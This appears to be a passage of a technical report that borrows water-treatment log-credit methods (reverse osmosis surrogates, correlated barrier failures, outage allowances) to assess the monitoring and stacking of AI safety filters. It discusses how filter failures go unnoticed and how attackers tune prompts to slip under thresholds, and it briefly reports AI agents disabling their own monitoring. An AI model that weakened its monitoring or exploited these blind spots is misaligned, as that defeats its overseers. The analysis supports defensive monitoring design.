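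Fast monitoring is especially important for ultraviolet reactors. Seacord and colleagues note that a power failure can cut a reactor's pathogen reduction from more than 4 logs to zero, while a damaged membrane usually lets only a small share of the water through untreated.

Operators calculate the chlorine dose by multiplying the chlorine concentration by the contact time, which they work out from the flow. If the flow doubles, the contact time halves. NHMRC's *Validation of barrier performance*, part of Australia's drinking-water guidelines, recommends measuring free chlorine, temperature and pH at the end of the contact time. This is cautious because chlorine decays along the way and its concentration is lowest there.

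Disinfectants work more slowly in cold water. The effect is large in the federal table for ozone, which also uses concentration multiplied by contact time. A product of 12 milligram-minutes per litre receives credit for 3 logs against *Cryptosporidium* at 20°C but only about 1.2 logs at 10°C.

### Why reverse osmosis gets so little credit

Reverse osmosis membranes have pores 0.4 to 0.9 nanometres wide, much smaller than norovirus, which is about 27 nanometres across. According to USC ReWater Center's *Pathogen Reduction Crediting for Reverse Osmosis* (2025), intact systems remove 6 logs of viruses or more. Seacord and colleagues give a typical range of 5 to more than 6 logs for MS2, but regulators usually grant only 1.5 to 2 logs of credit.

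This is because most plants monitor the membrane through surrogates. They measure total organic carbon or electrical conductivity, which depends on dissolved salts, before and after the membrane. Salt ions are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than MS2, and some diffuse through even a perfect membrane. An intact system reduces conductivity and organic carbon by only about 97% to 99%, or 1.5 to 2 logs.

Seacord and colleagues compared several surrogates on one reverse osmosis unit at the Yucaipa Valley Water District in California:

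| Substance or property | Log reduction |
| --- | --- |
| MS2 | at least 5.1 |
| Uranine, a fluorescent dye | 3.5 |
| Sulfate | 2.8 |
| Conductivity | 1.3 |

The MS2 figure covers five tests, including one after the engineers had drilled a hole 1.6 millimetres wide in a fitting.

Some of their assumptions for a hypothetical plant show why conductivity can't prove more. The incoming water has a conductivity of 1,200 microsiemens per centimetre, the treated water has 40, and the intact membranes remove 5 logs of viruses. If some water leaks past the membranes untreated, the arithmetic gives:

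| Share of water leaking past | Virus removal (logs) | Conductivity of treated water | Conductivity removal (logs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.0 | 40 | 1.48 |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 40.1 | 1.48 |
| 0.1% | 3.0 | 41.2 | 1.46 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 51.6 | 1.37 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 156 | 0.89 |

A leak of 0.1% lets through about 100 times as many viruses as before but raises the conductivity by only 3%, which could also result from a change in water temperature. Virus removal would fall below 1.5 logs only if the leak exceeded about 3%, and the conductivity would then nearly double. Conductivity can therefore support a credit of about 1.5 logs, but it can't distinguish 3 logs of virus removal from 5.

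Real damage has a similar effect. In an earlier test that Seacord and colleagues describe, engineers removed some of the O-rings, the rubber seals that separate treated from untreated water. MS2 removal fell from about 4 logs to 2, while conductivity removal fell only from 1.5 to about 1. A credit based on conductivity would still have been safe, since it was lower than the virus removal before and after the damage. But a utility could not have used conductivity to claim 4 logs for the intact system.

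Conductivity can also rise without any loss of virus removal. Chlorine can damage the thin top layer of the membrane so that more salt passes, but the ultrafiltration layer underneath still holds back viruses. Cleaning the membrane can have the same effect for a few days.

A better surrogate would match virus removal in both intact and damaged membranes. Sulfate and strontium come closer than conductivity, and California has approved strontium at some sites, with a credit of 2.5 logs. Fluorescent dyes can demonstrate higher removal, but uranine colours the waste stream and breaks down in ultraviolet light. In pilot tests at the Southern Nevada Water Authority, engineers added enough of each marker to demonstrate 4 logs of removal, but none reached that level because small amounts diffused through the membranes.

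Seacord and colleagues favour conductivity profiling, which separately measures the water from each pressure vessel, a tube containing several membranes. A large unit may have 150 vessels, and a leak in one is hard to detect once its water has mixed with the rest. The leaking vessel stands out when measured separately because diffusion raises the conductivity in every vessel, while the leak raises it in only one. The method takes the median vessel as normal and attributes any excess of the average over the median to leaks. Seacord and colleagues capped the result at 5 logs and obtained 3.2 to 4.7 at the Orange County Water District. In Yucaipa, profiling revealed a cracked membrane while the whole unit was still removing more than 5 logs of MS2.

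The method could miss damage that affected most vessels equally, because the median would rise with the average. The group recommends checking the results periodically with another surrogate such as sulfate. The USC ReWater Center says profiling needs more research before regulators can approve it.

The lack of credit for reverse osmosis affects the design of the whole plant. According to EPA, California requires direct reuse plants to be designed for 20 logs of virus reduction and credits no single process with more than 6. If reverse osmosis earns 2, three other processes must each earn the maximum, or the utility has to add a fifth process. Texas gives reverse osmosis no pathogen credit. Federal guidance does not accept bulk measures such as conductivity as direct integrity tests, and some states apply that guidance strictly.

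Some evidence from working plants also supports caution. Betancourt (2023) monitored 15 viruses at reuse facilities in Arizona, Colorado and Virginia for *Indicator Viruses to Confirm Advanced Physical Treatment*. Human gut viruses occasionally appeared in treated water, even where organic carbon was below its target of 0.5 milligrams per litre. Betancourt found no statistically significant correlation between virus removal and any of the non-microbial surrogates.

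The surrogates may still be useful. Virus counts close to the detection limit are erratic, and a plant that is working normally has few failures to compare with the surrogate readings. Most of the measurements also counted viral genes rather than live viruses. But the results do show that a good organic carbon reading doesn't prove the water is free of viruses.

### Milwaukee, 1993

In spring 1993, *Cryptosporidium* passed through the filters of one of Milwaukee's two drinking-water plants. Mac Kenzie, Hoxie and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1994) estimated that 403,000 people fell ill with watery diarrhoea.

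Tests of the treated water for coliforms, bacteria that utilities use as a sign of sewage contamination, were negative throughout. Chlorine kills coliforms easily but has little effect on *Cryptosporidium*, so the tests showed that the chlorine was working but did not detect the filter's failure.

Turbidity did begin to rise sharply around 23 March, and it reached 1.7 NTU on two days at the end of the month, more than 11 times the level that now triggers a pressure test on a membrane. The water still met the standards then in force. Health officials started investigating on 5 April, after reports of widespread absences from work and school. The city told people to boil their water on 7 April, when turbidity had been high for about two weeks.

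The coliform test was the wrong surrogate because its results could be clean even when the filter failed. Turbidity was a useful surrogate, but its limit was too loose. A stricter one could have prompted action much earlier, although turbidity alone could not have shown how many oocysts were in the water.

### Test prompts in live AI traffic

An AI developer also needs to know whether a filter still works after validation. The three criteria for membrane tests carry over fairly directly. Resolution would be the narrowest gap that affects the measurement, such as a failure in one language. Sensitivity would be the highest credit the measurement can verify. Frequency would be how often the developer gets a result.

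The closest equivalent of a daily pressure test is to inject known harmful prompts into live traffic. As in the challenge test, the developer has to supply a recorded harmful answer with each prompt in case the model refuses. If the filter includes a probe, the model must process that answer as though it were generating it. The test also has to follow the same route through the software as a user's request, and the system must discard the output.

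A run of 300 varied test prompts without a miss verifies 2 logs. One run every 15 minutes would take 28,800 prompts a day, or 0.03% of the traffic of a service that handles 100 million exchanges a day.

Such a test can detect faults quickly. Suppose a filter normally misses one test prompt in 1,000, and a software fault raises this to one in 100. If two misses among 300 prompts trigger an alarm, each run has an 80% chance of detecting the fault. A filter without the fault would set off the alarm in about 4% of runs, or three to four times a day. The developer could respond to each alarm with a larger test before shutting anything down, much as high turbidity leads to a pressure test.

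The main weakness is that known prompts reveal only failures that affect known kinds of harm. If the developer also uses the prompts for training, the filter may go on catching them after it has started to miss other harmful text. The prompts would then be as misleading as Milwaukee's coliform tests. The developer should keep the test prompts out of the training data and regularly add new ones, including examples of newly discovered attacks.

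### Flag rates and classifier scores

A filter's flag rate, the share of traffic it flags, can be measured continuously with almost no effort. On a busy service, it can reveal a complete failure within moments. In the earlier example of 100 million exchanges, the filter flagged 9,900 harmful exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones, together 0.06% of the total. At that rate, 10,000 consecutive exchanges would pass without a flag by chance only about once in 400 times.

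Partial failures are much harder to detect. If the same filter started missing half of the harmful exchanges, its credit would fall from 2 logs to 0.3. But it would still flag the 50,000 harmless exchanges, so the total number of flags would fall by only 8%. A change in what users ask about could easily have the same effect. The harmless flags hide the failure, just as salt diffusing through an intact membrane hides a leak.

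A new kind of miss may not change the flag rate, which counts only what the filter catches. If attackers use a new method that the filter never catches to obtain 1,000 more harmful outputs, the filter still flags the same 59,900 exchanges, but the number of harmful outputs that get through rises from 100 to 1,100. Its miss rate is now one in 10, so its credit should be 1 log instead of 2.

Classifier scores contain more information because the filter scores every exchange, including those it lets through. A growing number of scores just below the threshold might mean that attackers are adapting their prompts until they pass. The developer could also compare scores across languages, interfaces and software versions, as conductivity profiling compares readings across vessels. A fault confined to a group that makes up 1% of traffic may be invisible in the overall average but obvious in that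 group's scores.

An attack that completely fools a filter will get the same low score from it as a harmless exchange. Scores from a different kind of filter would be more useful, since an attack that fools one may not fool the other. Even then, the developer can't tell from a shift in scores how much log reduction the first filter has lost, so a shift can be a reason to run a test but isn't enough to support a log reduction credit.

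### Human review

Human reviewers can look for the harm itself instead of a surrogate, but as with sampling finished water, the harm is so rare that a sample will probably miss it. In the example, the filter originally let through 100 harmful outputs in 100 million exchanges. Reviewers who read 10,000 exchanges at random would have about a 1% chance of finding one. After the new attack raised the number to 1,100, the chance would be only about 10%.

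Reviewers can find more failures by reading the most suspicious exchanges first. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes a method called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose the data most worth evaluating. But reviewers can't estimate the overall miss rate from exchanges selected this way unless they know how likely each one was to be selected. They will also miss the same failures as the filter if the selection method has the same weaknesses.

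Human review is usually too slow to stop an attack in progress, but reviewers can recognise a kind of harm missing from the test prompts. The developer can then add examples to the next day's tests.

### Checking the surrogate and losing the credit

Before relying on any of these measurements, a developer should deliberately damage a copy of the filter, as the engineers did when they removed the O-rings. The developer could raise the blocking threshold, disconnect the second stage or bypass the filter for one language, then use a challenge set to measure how much the miss rate rose. The developer could also check whether each surrogate changed enough to trigger an alarm, because a surrogate that looks normal when the filter is broken is no evidence that the filter is working.

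If developers followed the federal rule for membranes, a filter's credit would be the lower of the reduction it achieved in the challenge test and the reduction its monitoring can verify. A filter that achieved a 3-log reduction in the challenge test would receive only 2 logs of credit if the developer checked it with 300 test prompts at a time. If the developer monitored only the flag rate, the filter could receive hardly any credit.

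Under California's rule, the filter would also lose its credit whenever the monitoring stopped. Broken software could cause this, and so could the model itself. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases of AI agents weakening their own monitoring during routine work (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The developer therefore needs to run the monitoring on a system the model has no permission to change, and to treat missing data as a failed test.

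## Adding the credits: independent and shared failures

Adding a plant's credits gives the correct total only if each barrier works as well on organisms that survived the previous barrier as on other organisms. The same condition applies to AI filters.

### What the sum assumes

Some harmful outputs are harder to catch than others. For a particular output x, let m₁(x) be the probability that one filter misses it and m₂(x) the probability that another filter does. The average of each over all harmful outputs is that filter's miss rate. If both filters examine everything and either can block it, the share that gets past both is:

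joint miss rate = (miss rate 1 × miss rate 2) + Cov(m₁, m₂)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two filters tend to miss the same outputs and negative if each is strong where the other is weak. Adding log credits assumes that the covariance is zero.

Suppose that two filters each miss 1% of harmful outputs:

| Share of each filter's misses that the other also misses | Outputs that get past both | Log reduction |
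| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 4.0 |
| 2% | 1 in 5,000 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 2.0 |

If two filters are each credited with 2 logs and half of each filter's misses fall on the same outputs, the pair achieves about 2.3 logs instead of 4, so the second filter adds only 0.3.

At 10% overlap, the correlation between the two filters' misses is only about 0.09, but it reduces their combined credit by a whole log. Better filters lose more. Two filters that each miss one output in 1,000 would achieve 6 logs together if they were independent, but they achieve about 4 with the same correlation. When two equally good filters have a correlation of ρ, the second can never add more than log₁₀(1/ρ), which is about 1 log here, however rarely it misses.

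The same thing can happen in water. Suppose that one virus in 1,000 sits inside a particle that shields it completely from both chlorine and ultraviolet light. Two disinfection processes that each achieve 4 logs on free-floating viruses would together achieve 3 logs, not 8. A membrane would help much more than a third disinfectant because it would strain out the particles.

Barriers can also fail at the same time rather than on the same organisms. If two 4-log barriers both stop working for the same hour once a year while the water keeps flowing, the average reduction over the year is 3.9 logs. If they fail in different hours, it is 7.5 logs.

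### How California limits the assumption

The National Research Council's *Issues in Potable Reuse* (1998) recommended that reuse projects have "multiple, independent barriers", and EPA uses almost the same words to describe what California requires. But none of the ten elements of a Californian validation study asks whether barriers fail together. The California Code of Regulations instead limits how a utility can put its total together. For each of the three reference pathogens:

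- at least four separate processes must each earn 1 log or more;
- no process may earn more than 6 logs;
- the train must use at least three different mechanisms.

The three mechanisms are the membrane, chemical and ultraviolet treatment described earlier, and each must provide at least 1 log.

Even without the four-process rule, a utility would need four processes against viruses, because the cap of 6 logs per process limits three processes to 18 of the 20 logs that the design needs. Three processes could reach the 15 logs required against *Cryptosporidium*, so there the utility needs a fourth only because of the rule.

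The State Water Resources Control Board reasons that a change in the water that weakens one barrier may leave a different kind of barrier unaffected. It decided against requiring a fourth mechanism because that might force utilities to install treatment that was not cost-effective. The diversity rule is fairly weak because the three required mechanisms have to provide only 3 logs between them, so up to 17 of the 20 virus logs could come from processes that work in similar ways. The board accepts this because it doesn't want to discourage new kinds of treatment.

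The rules also treat a loss of diversity less severely than a loss of logs. If a plant falls below 16 logs for viruses, it must stop delivering water. If it runs fewer than four processes or three mechanisms but still has enough logs, it can keep supplying water, though the utility must deal with the interruption immediately and notify the board.

An AI regulator could copy the structure of these rules before it had good data on shared failures. For example, it could cap each filter's credit at 2 logs and require at least 1 log each from a classifier that reads text and a probe that reads activations. The cap would limit how much credit a developer could lose from one bad validation, but it would not stop two filters from missing the same outputs.

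### How independent are the barriers in a real plant?

Pecson and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on treatment requirements, say that failures affecting pathogen control are rare and that a process's performance does not depend on the processes upstream. They cite three earlier studies, including one of their own, *Reliability of pathogen control in direct potable reuse* (Pecson, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). For that study, they spent a year monitoring a demonstration plant that treated about 3.8 million litres a day with the same five kinds of treatment as San Diego's. They found no sign that the processes depended on one another.

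But no process had a critical failure during that year, so the data can show that ordinary variations in performance were unrelated, but not whether serious failures would be. The group had to use hypothetical failures to study that.

Pecson, Ashbolt and colleagues (2021) report in *Tools to Evaluate Quantitative Microbial Risk and Plant Performance/Reliability* that Tng and colleagues (2015) studied mechanical reliability in advanced treatment plants. Only a small fraction of breakdowns could affect water quality, but these still amounted to about two critical failures a year for every three processes.

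At that rate, independent failures would almost never coincide. Suppose a plant has five processes, and critical failures occur at random and last an hour each. Two would overlap about once in 1,000 years. A single shared cause that disabled two processes for an hour once a decade would make double failures about 100 times as common. The rate of double failures therefore depends almost entirely on shared causes, which are also the hardest to study in a year or two of normal operation.

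Failures can spread through the water itself. WateReuse's *From Collection System to Tap*, a description of a research project, calls potable reuse treatment "interdependent" and warns of a possible "domino effect". For example, if reverse osmosis fails, the water reaching the ultraviolet reactor may absorb more light, which lowers the dose. Researchers have also modelled how an ultrafiltration failure could weaken ozone and ultraviolet treatment downstream.

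In their 2021 report, Pecson and colleagues ask how likely this double failure is in practice, because a meter that measures how well the water transmits ultraviolet light could shut the plant down first. If the meter works, the result is an interruption in supply instead of a double failure. They recommend that regulators investigate this rather than assume an answer.

An appendix to the National Research Council's 1998 report describes a way to calculate such effects. For each process, an engineer specifies the distribution of outgoing water quality for each possible incoming quality, rather than a fixed ratio of outgoing to incoming pathogens. Integrating over the whole train then gives the distribution for the finished water. This method is more general than adding logs, but it needs far more data.

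Barriers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the water. A power failure can turn off both ultraviolet lamps and chemical pumps, which is dangerous if water continues to flow. California requires a central control system to track the credits of every process, so a fault in that system could conceal several failures at once. The same operators may calibrate the sensors on every barrier and repeat one mistake on all of them. Separate agencies may also manage wastewater and drinking water, and WateReuse's project set out to examine communication and control problems within and between the agencies.

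Good evidence on any of this is scarce. In 1998, Haas and Trussell wrote in *Frameworks for assessing reliability of multiple, independent barriers in potable water reuse* that engineers needed much more information about how processes fail. The 2021 report still called for that information, and suggested it was lacking partly because the data depend on operators documenting their own errors.

AI filters can also fail from shared causes. Two filters may run on the same servers, learn from the same synthetic examples and enforce the same written rules. If the software releases an answer whenever a filter takes too long to respond, one overloaded server can disable both. A category of harm that the rules leave out will get past every filter trained on them.

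### Cascades, where misses add

So far, each filter has examined everything. In a cascade like Anthropic's, the second stage sees only what the first has flagged, so the miss rates add instead of multiplying:

total miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

Here m₂ is the second stage's miss rate on the harmful outputs that reach it. If both rates are 1%, the total miss rate is 1.99%, a reduction of 1.7 logs. By adding the credits, the developer would claim 4 logs and overstate the reduction by a factor of about 200.

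Shared misses slightly help a cascade. If the second stage would have missed exactly the outputs that the first stage missed, it catches everything that reaches it, and the total miss rate is 1%, or 2 logs. A developer who chose two very different filters to avoid shared misses would benefit only if both filters examined all the traffic.

Letting Anthropic's probe block exchanges by itself would cause far more false alarms, however. The probe flags about 5.5% of real traffic, and users would get at least 100 times as many refusals.

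A cascade's credit cannot exceed that of its first stage. In the earlier two-classifier design, the first classifier passed about 10% of traffic to the second. Cunningham and colleagues set the first classifier's threshold so that it flagged "the vast majority" of examples from internal red-teaming. If that means 99%, the cascade's credit is at most 2 logs, even with a perfect second stage, and 99.9% would raise the limit to 3.

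The nearest published figure for the production system is the probe's attack success rate of 1.4%, measured at a stricter threshold that flagged only 0.1% of WildChat conversations. A probe that flags 5.5% of traffic should miss fewer attacks, but an assessor would need to know how many fewer.

The production system also differs from a simple cascade because it averages the two stages' scores, so neither stage can block an escalated exchange alone. The system can still refuse when the probe's score is only slightly raised, provided the classifier's score is very high. But if the classifier completely misses a harmful exchange, its low score can cancel out a high score from the probe. An assessor should therefore test the two stages together as one barrier and give them one credit.

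### Separately written programs

Software engineers tried to make failures independent long before AI filters existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes a majority vote. Engineers hoped that people who worked separately would make different mistakes.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs.

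Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of them. In one case, programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles. That is true in exact arithmetic, but not with the limited precision that the specification required.

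In their counts, an average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, a reduction of 3.2 logs. An average pair failed together on about 13 in a million, a reduction of 4.9 logs. If the failures had been independent, the reduction would have been 6.4 logs. The second version therefore added 1.7 logs, which is useful but only about half of the 3.2 logs expected from its own failure rate.

A year earlier, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained why this should happen, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). They let θ(x) stand for the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. For two versions written independently:

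probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

A variance cannot be negative, so the two versions will fail together more often than independence predicts unless every input is equally difficult. This happens even if the teams never communicate or share code, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

The effect can be large. Suppose that any filter has a 90% chance of missing the 1% of harmful outputs that are best disguised, and a 0.1% chance of missing each of the others. Each filter then misses about 1% of harmful outputs on average. Two filters built independently would both miss 0.81% of them, so the pair would achieve 2.1 logs instead of 4.

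Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). If the teams use different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance. A covariance can be zero or negative, so two versions may fail together only as often as independence predicts, or less often if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. This is the best argument for California's rule on mechanisms. Two ultraviolet reactors from different manufacturers would still be least effective against the same viruses, but a membrane and a reactor may not be.

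### Shared mistakes in language models

Many AI filters are language models, and developers might hope to make them independent by using models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

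Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues likewise found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, which adds to the earlier concern about using one language model to grade another's misses.

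Neither study measured how often two safety filters miss the same harmful output. The covariance formula depends on how often two models are wrong on the same question, whether or not they choose the same wrong answer. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that filters from different suppliers work by different mechanisms.

Changing what the filter reads seems more promising. When Cunningham and colleagues combined their probe, which reads activations, with a small external classifier, the pair let through fewer attacks than two external classifiers did and used less compute. The comparison slightly overstates how well all the pairs performed, because the researchers chose each pair's weighting using the same attacks they tested it on.

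The probe and the classifiers were far from independent, though. All of them were trained on the same kind of synthetic data, and in this experiment the probe's training labels came from another Constitutional Classifier. If that classifier wrongly labelled harmful text harmless, the probe would have learned the same mistake. The lower agreement between their rankings of the attacks is weak evidence of independence, because two filters can rank most attacks differently and still both miss the hardest ones.

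The same problem affects the methods developers use to make the model itself safe. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, begin by calculating how often ten safety techniques would all fail together if each fails one time in ten. The answer is once in 10 billion cases (10 logs) if the failures are independent, and once in ten (1 log) if they are perfectly correlated.

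Dung and Mai then considered seven techniques and judged which of seven general conditions could defeat each one. The techniques include training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and debates between AI systems in front of a human judge. The table counts the techniques that they clearly marked as vulnerable:

| Condition | Techniques vulnerable, out of 7 |
| --- | --- |
| The model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways | 6 |
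| Capabilities grow extremely far or in sudden jumps | 4 |
| The model starts pretending to be aligned early in its development | 4 |
| Training on a narrow task makes the model misbehave broadly | 4 |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | 4 |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3 |
| Developers can't or won't pay the cost of safety | 2 |

The cheapest techniques share the most weaknesses. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one have five of the seven in common. By this count, a developer who used all three would be no better protected than one who used only human feedback, because those five are the only weaknesses human feedback has.

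Debate combined with representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour through its internal activations, looks much better. Only dangerous generalisation would clearly make both fail. But Dung and Mai point out that nobody has shown debate working in a state-of-the-art general model.

These are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deceptive alignment or collusion, which is inconsistent with their text, where they say it may be prone to both. A shared weakness shows only that the covariance could be positive, not how large it is.

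Their advice on priorities does follow from the arithmetic, however. They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures are less correlated with those of existing techniques, even if it fails more often. Suppose a developer already has a filter that misses 1%. Adding an independent filter that misses 10% brings the total to 3 logs, while adding one that misses 1% but shares half its misses with the existing filter brings it to only 2.3.

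Dung and Mai leave monitoring out of their analysis but consider it promising because it differs so much from the training methods they studied. An output filter can still work when the model's training has failed, as long as the filter did not learn what counts as harm from the same flawed source.

### Testing the whole pipeline

Unlike water utilities, AI developers can measure the joint miss rate directly. To demonstrate 16 logs across a whole plant, a utility would have to add 10 quadrillion phages for every one it could detect at the outlet. A developer can send the same harmful outputs through every filter and count how many get past them all. The result includes the covariance, so the developer doesn't have to estimate it separately.

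Testing two filters together takes more data than testing them separately. Separate tests for 2 logs each take only 600 harmful outputs in total. Showing directly that the pair achieves 4 logs takes 30,000, with none getting past both filters, which is a lot of text but possible. At 6 logs the developer would need 3 million, and the duplicates and grading errors described earlier would become a serious obstacle.

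A smaller joint test can still expose a large overlap. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of 3,000 outputs. If their misses were independent, the expected number of joint misses would be 0.3, so the developer would most likely see none. If half their misses were shared, the developer would see about 15. By the rule of three, a test with no joint misses would support a 3-log credit for the pair. An assessor could therefore let a developer add the separate credits, but only up to the total that the joint test supports.

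The developer can also save money by running the cheaper filter on everything and testing the expensive one only on what the cheaper filter missed. If the cheaper filter misses 300 of 30,000 outputs and the expensive one catches all 300, the expensive filter gets 2 logs of credit in addition to the cheaper filter's credit. This test measures how well a barrier works on what has already survived another barrier, which adding logs does not show.

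The test has to use representative outputs, because the covariance depends on which outputs are in the set. Two filters that both fail in Swahili will look independent in a test that contains only English. A joint test on ordinary harmful outputs also provides little evidence about how the filters would perform against attackers who look for shared weaknesses.

A laboratory test may also miss shared causes of failure that arise only in the running service, such as an overloaded server or a faulty software update. The developer can look for these by mixing the test prompts into live traffic, running them through the complete pipeline, and recording every filter's decision on each one. If several filters start missing the same prompts at the same time, the developer should suspect the software they share before the filters themselves.

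## Allowing for failures that go unnoticed

The summed credits apply only when every barrier is working. Barriers sometimes fail, and monitoring may take several minutes to detect a failure or miss it altogether. California therefore requires utilities to design direct reuse plants for 4 logs more than the risk goal requires. This raises the minimum of 16 logs for viruses, 10 for *Giardia* and 11 for *Cryptosporidium* to design totals of 20, 14 and 15.

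One commenter on the draft rules asked the state to let utilities choose between these extra logs and a system that diverts badly treated water. The State Water Resources Control Board refused because diversion works only when the monitoring detects a failure, and the extra logs are for failures it doesn't detect.

### Fifteen minutes without ultraviolet light

The California State Water Resources Control Board's *Derivation of Log Removal Values* bases the figure of 4 logs on a scenario in which a power interruption once a year turns off every lamp in an ultraviolet process with the maximum credit of 6 logs. The water keeps flowing for 15 minutes before anyone stops it.

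A day has 96 periods of 15 minutes. If each normally contributes one unit of risk, the day's total is 96. During the failure a million times as many organisms get through, so that period contributes 1,000,000 units and the total becomes 1,000,095. The day's risk has risen about 10,400-fold, or 4 logs. The general formula is:

rise in risk = 1 + f × (10^L − 1)

L is the credit of the failed barrier in logs, and f is the share of the day for which it was off.

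Without the extra logs, this failure would raise a person's risk of infection that day from 2.7 in 10 million to about one in 350. In a city of a million people, that would mean nearly 3,000 infections if the sewage held the maximum densities that the board assumes. A plant designed for 20 logs of virus reduction still drops below the minimum, to 14, during the failure, but it averages almost exactly 16 for the day.

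The board chose a cautious duration, since the control systems on ultraviolet reactors normally detect a power fault within seconds or minutes. It was less cautious in assuming that only one process fails. If the same power cut stopped a chlorine process that provides 4 logs of treatment while water continued to flow, the day's risk would rise by 8 logs, twice the increase the design allows for.

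The extra logs also have to come from other barriers. A stronger ultraviolet process would be no help while its lamps were off.

### Daily and annual goals

The answer of 4 logs depends on judging each day separately. A year has 35,040 periods of 15 minutes, so one failure of that length raises the year's total risk only about 30-fold, or 1.5 logs. The table applies the formula to longer failures of the same 6-log process, each happening once a year.

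| Duration of the failure | Extra logs needed to meet a daily goal | Extra logs needed to meet an annual goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 hour | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 6 hours | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| 24 hours | 6.0 | 3.4 |

The Florida Department of Environmental Protection's *Pathogen Requirements for Potable Reuse Systems* (2025) requires treatment that keeps the annual risk of acute gastroenteritis below one in 10,000.

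If California had used an annual goal, it could have required 2 extra logs instead of 4. The 15-minute failure would then cause about 30 infections in a city of a million, all from one day's water. The annual goal would allow 100 infections a year in that city, so the other 2 logs mainly prevent a small outbreak.

The calculation assumes that people drink the same amount in every 15-minute period, so everyone swallows some of the bad water. Pecson and colleagues point out that someone who drinks the whole 2 litres at once would be less likely to encounter a failure but would receive a much larger dose if they did. At low doses the average risk is the same, but nearly all of it falls on about one person in 96.

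The group also simulated a much harsher failure, using their own 10-log target for *Cryptosporidium*. They added 4 logs, then assumed that a 6-log process failed for 24 hours on 1% of days (three to four days a year). The plant met the daily goal on 99% of days and the annual goal in more than 99% of simulated years.

The daily result is not very informative about the extra logs. On a failed day the plant provides 8 logs, but in the group's own simulation, nearly every day required between 8.8 and 9.5. The plant misses the goal on failed days and meets it on the rest, as it would have without the extra logs. The annual result is more informative, because without the extra logs a single failed day would have used up the tolerable risk for many years.

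Pecson and colleagues disputed the basic virus requirement but also recommended 4 extra logs. The state's expert panel had suggested 5 in its analysis but accepted 4 as protective.

### Rules for running the plant

Barriers need repairs, so a plant can't always run at its full design total. The State Water Resources Control Board requires the full 20, 14 and 15 logs at least 90% of the time each month. That leaves about 72 hours a month when the plant may run on less, provided it stays above the minimum. If a failure goes unnoticed during those hours, there could be few or no extra logs to make up for it. If a plant falls short of 90% for two months in a row, the utility must find the cause, correct it and report to the board.

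If treatment falls below 16, 10 or 11 logs, the control system must automatically stop delivery before the badly treated water can flow from the failed process to the distribution system. The utility then has 60 minutes to notify the board and every water system that it supplies directly. To restart, it must evaluate and correct the fault, follow the restart procedure in its approved operations plan, and notify the board before any water leaves. It must also send the board an incident report.

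A utility may cover up to 2 of the 4 extra logs without treatment:

- **Blending with another approved source.** If recycled water makes up 1% of the flow, the credit is 2 logs.
- **Mixing in a reservoir.** This dilutes a short burst of bad water with water treated at other times. The utility has to show that the reservoir could absorb a failure lasting an hour.
- **Storage in an aquifer.** Viruses die off there at an assumed 0.033 logs a day, so 2 logs take about 60 days.

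The board stops at 2 logs because these measures can also fail without anyone noticing.

### A filter that stops for 15 minutes

Suppose an AI filter with 3 logs of credit stops working for 15 minutes while the model keeps answering. By the same formula, the day's harmful releases rise by a factor of 1 + 999/96, or about 11. If a developer needs 4 logs and has two independent filters worth 3 and 2, the one spare log is nearly enough to cover this failure on a daily goal.

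But the tolerable number of harmful outputs in the earlier target formula was a number per year. If each output does the same damage whenever it appears, the yearly total is what matters, and a single 15-minute outage adds only 3% to it. Longer outages are far more damaging:

| Time the 3-log filter is off in a year | Harmful releases, compared with a year without an outage | Average reduction over the year |
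| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 1.03 times | 3.0 logs |
| 9 hours | 2 times | 2.7 |
| 1 day | 4 times | 2.4 |
| 1 week | 20 times | 1.7 |
| 11 months | 900 times | 0.04 |

A filter that is off 1% of the time cannot average more than 2 logs, however well it did in its challenge test. To keep 3 logs, a developer has to find and repair silent failures within hours.

### How long outages last

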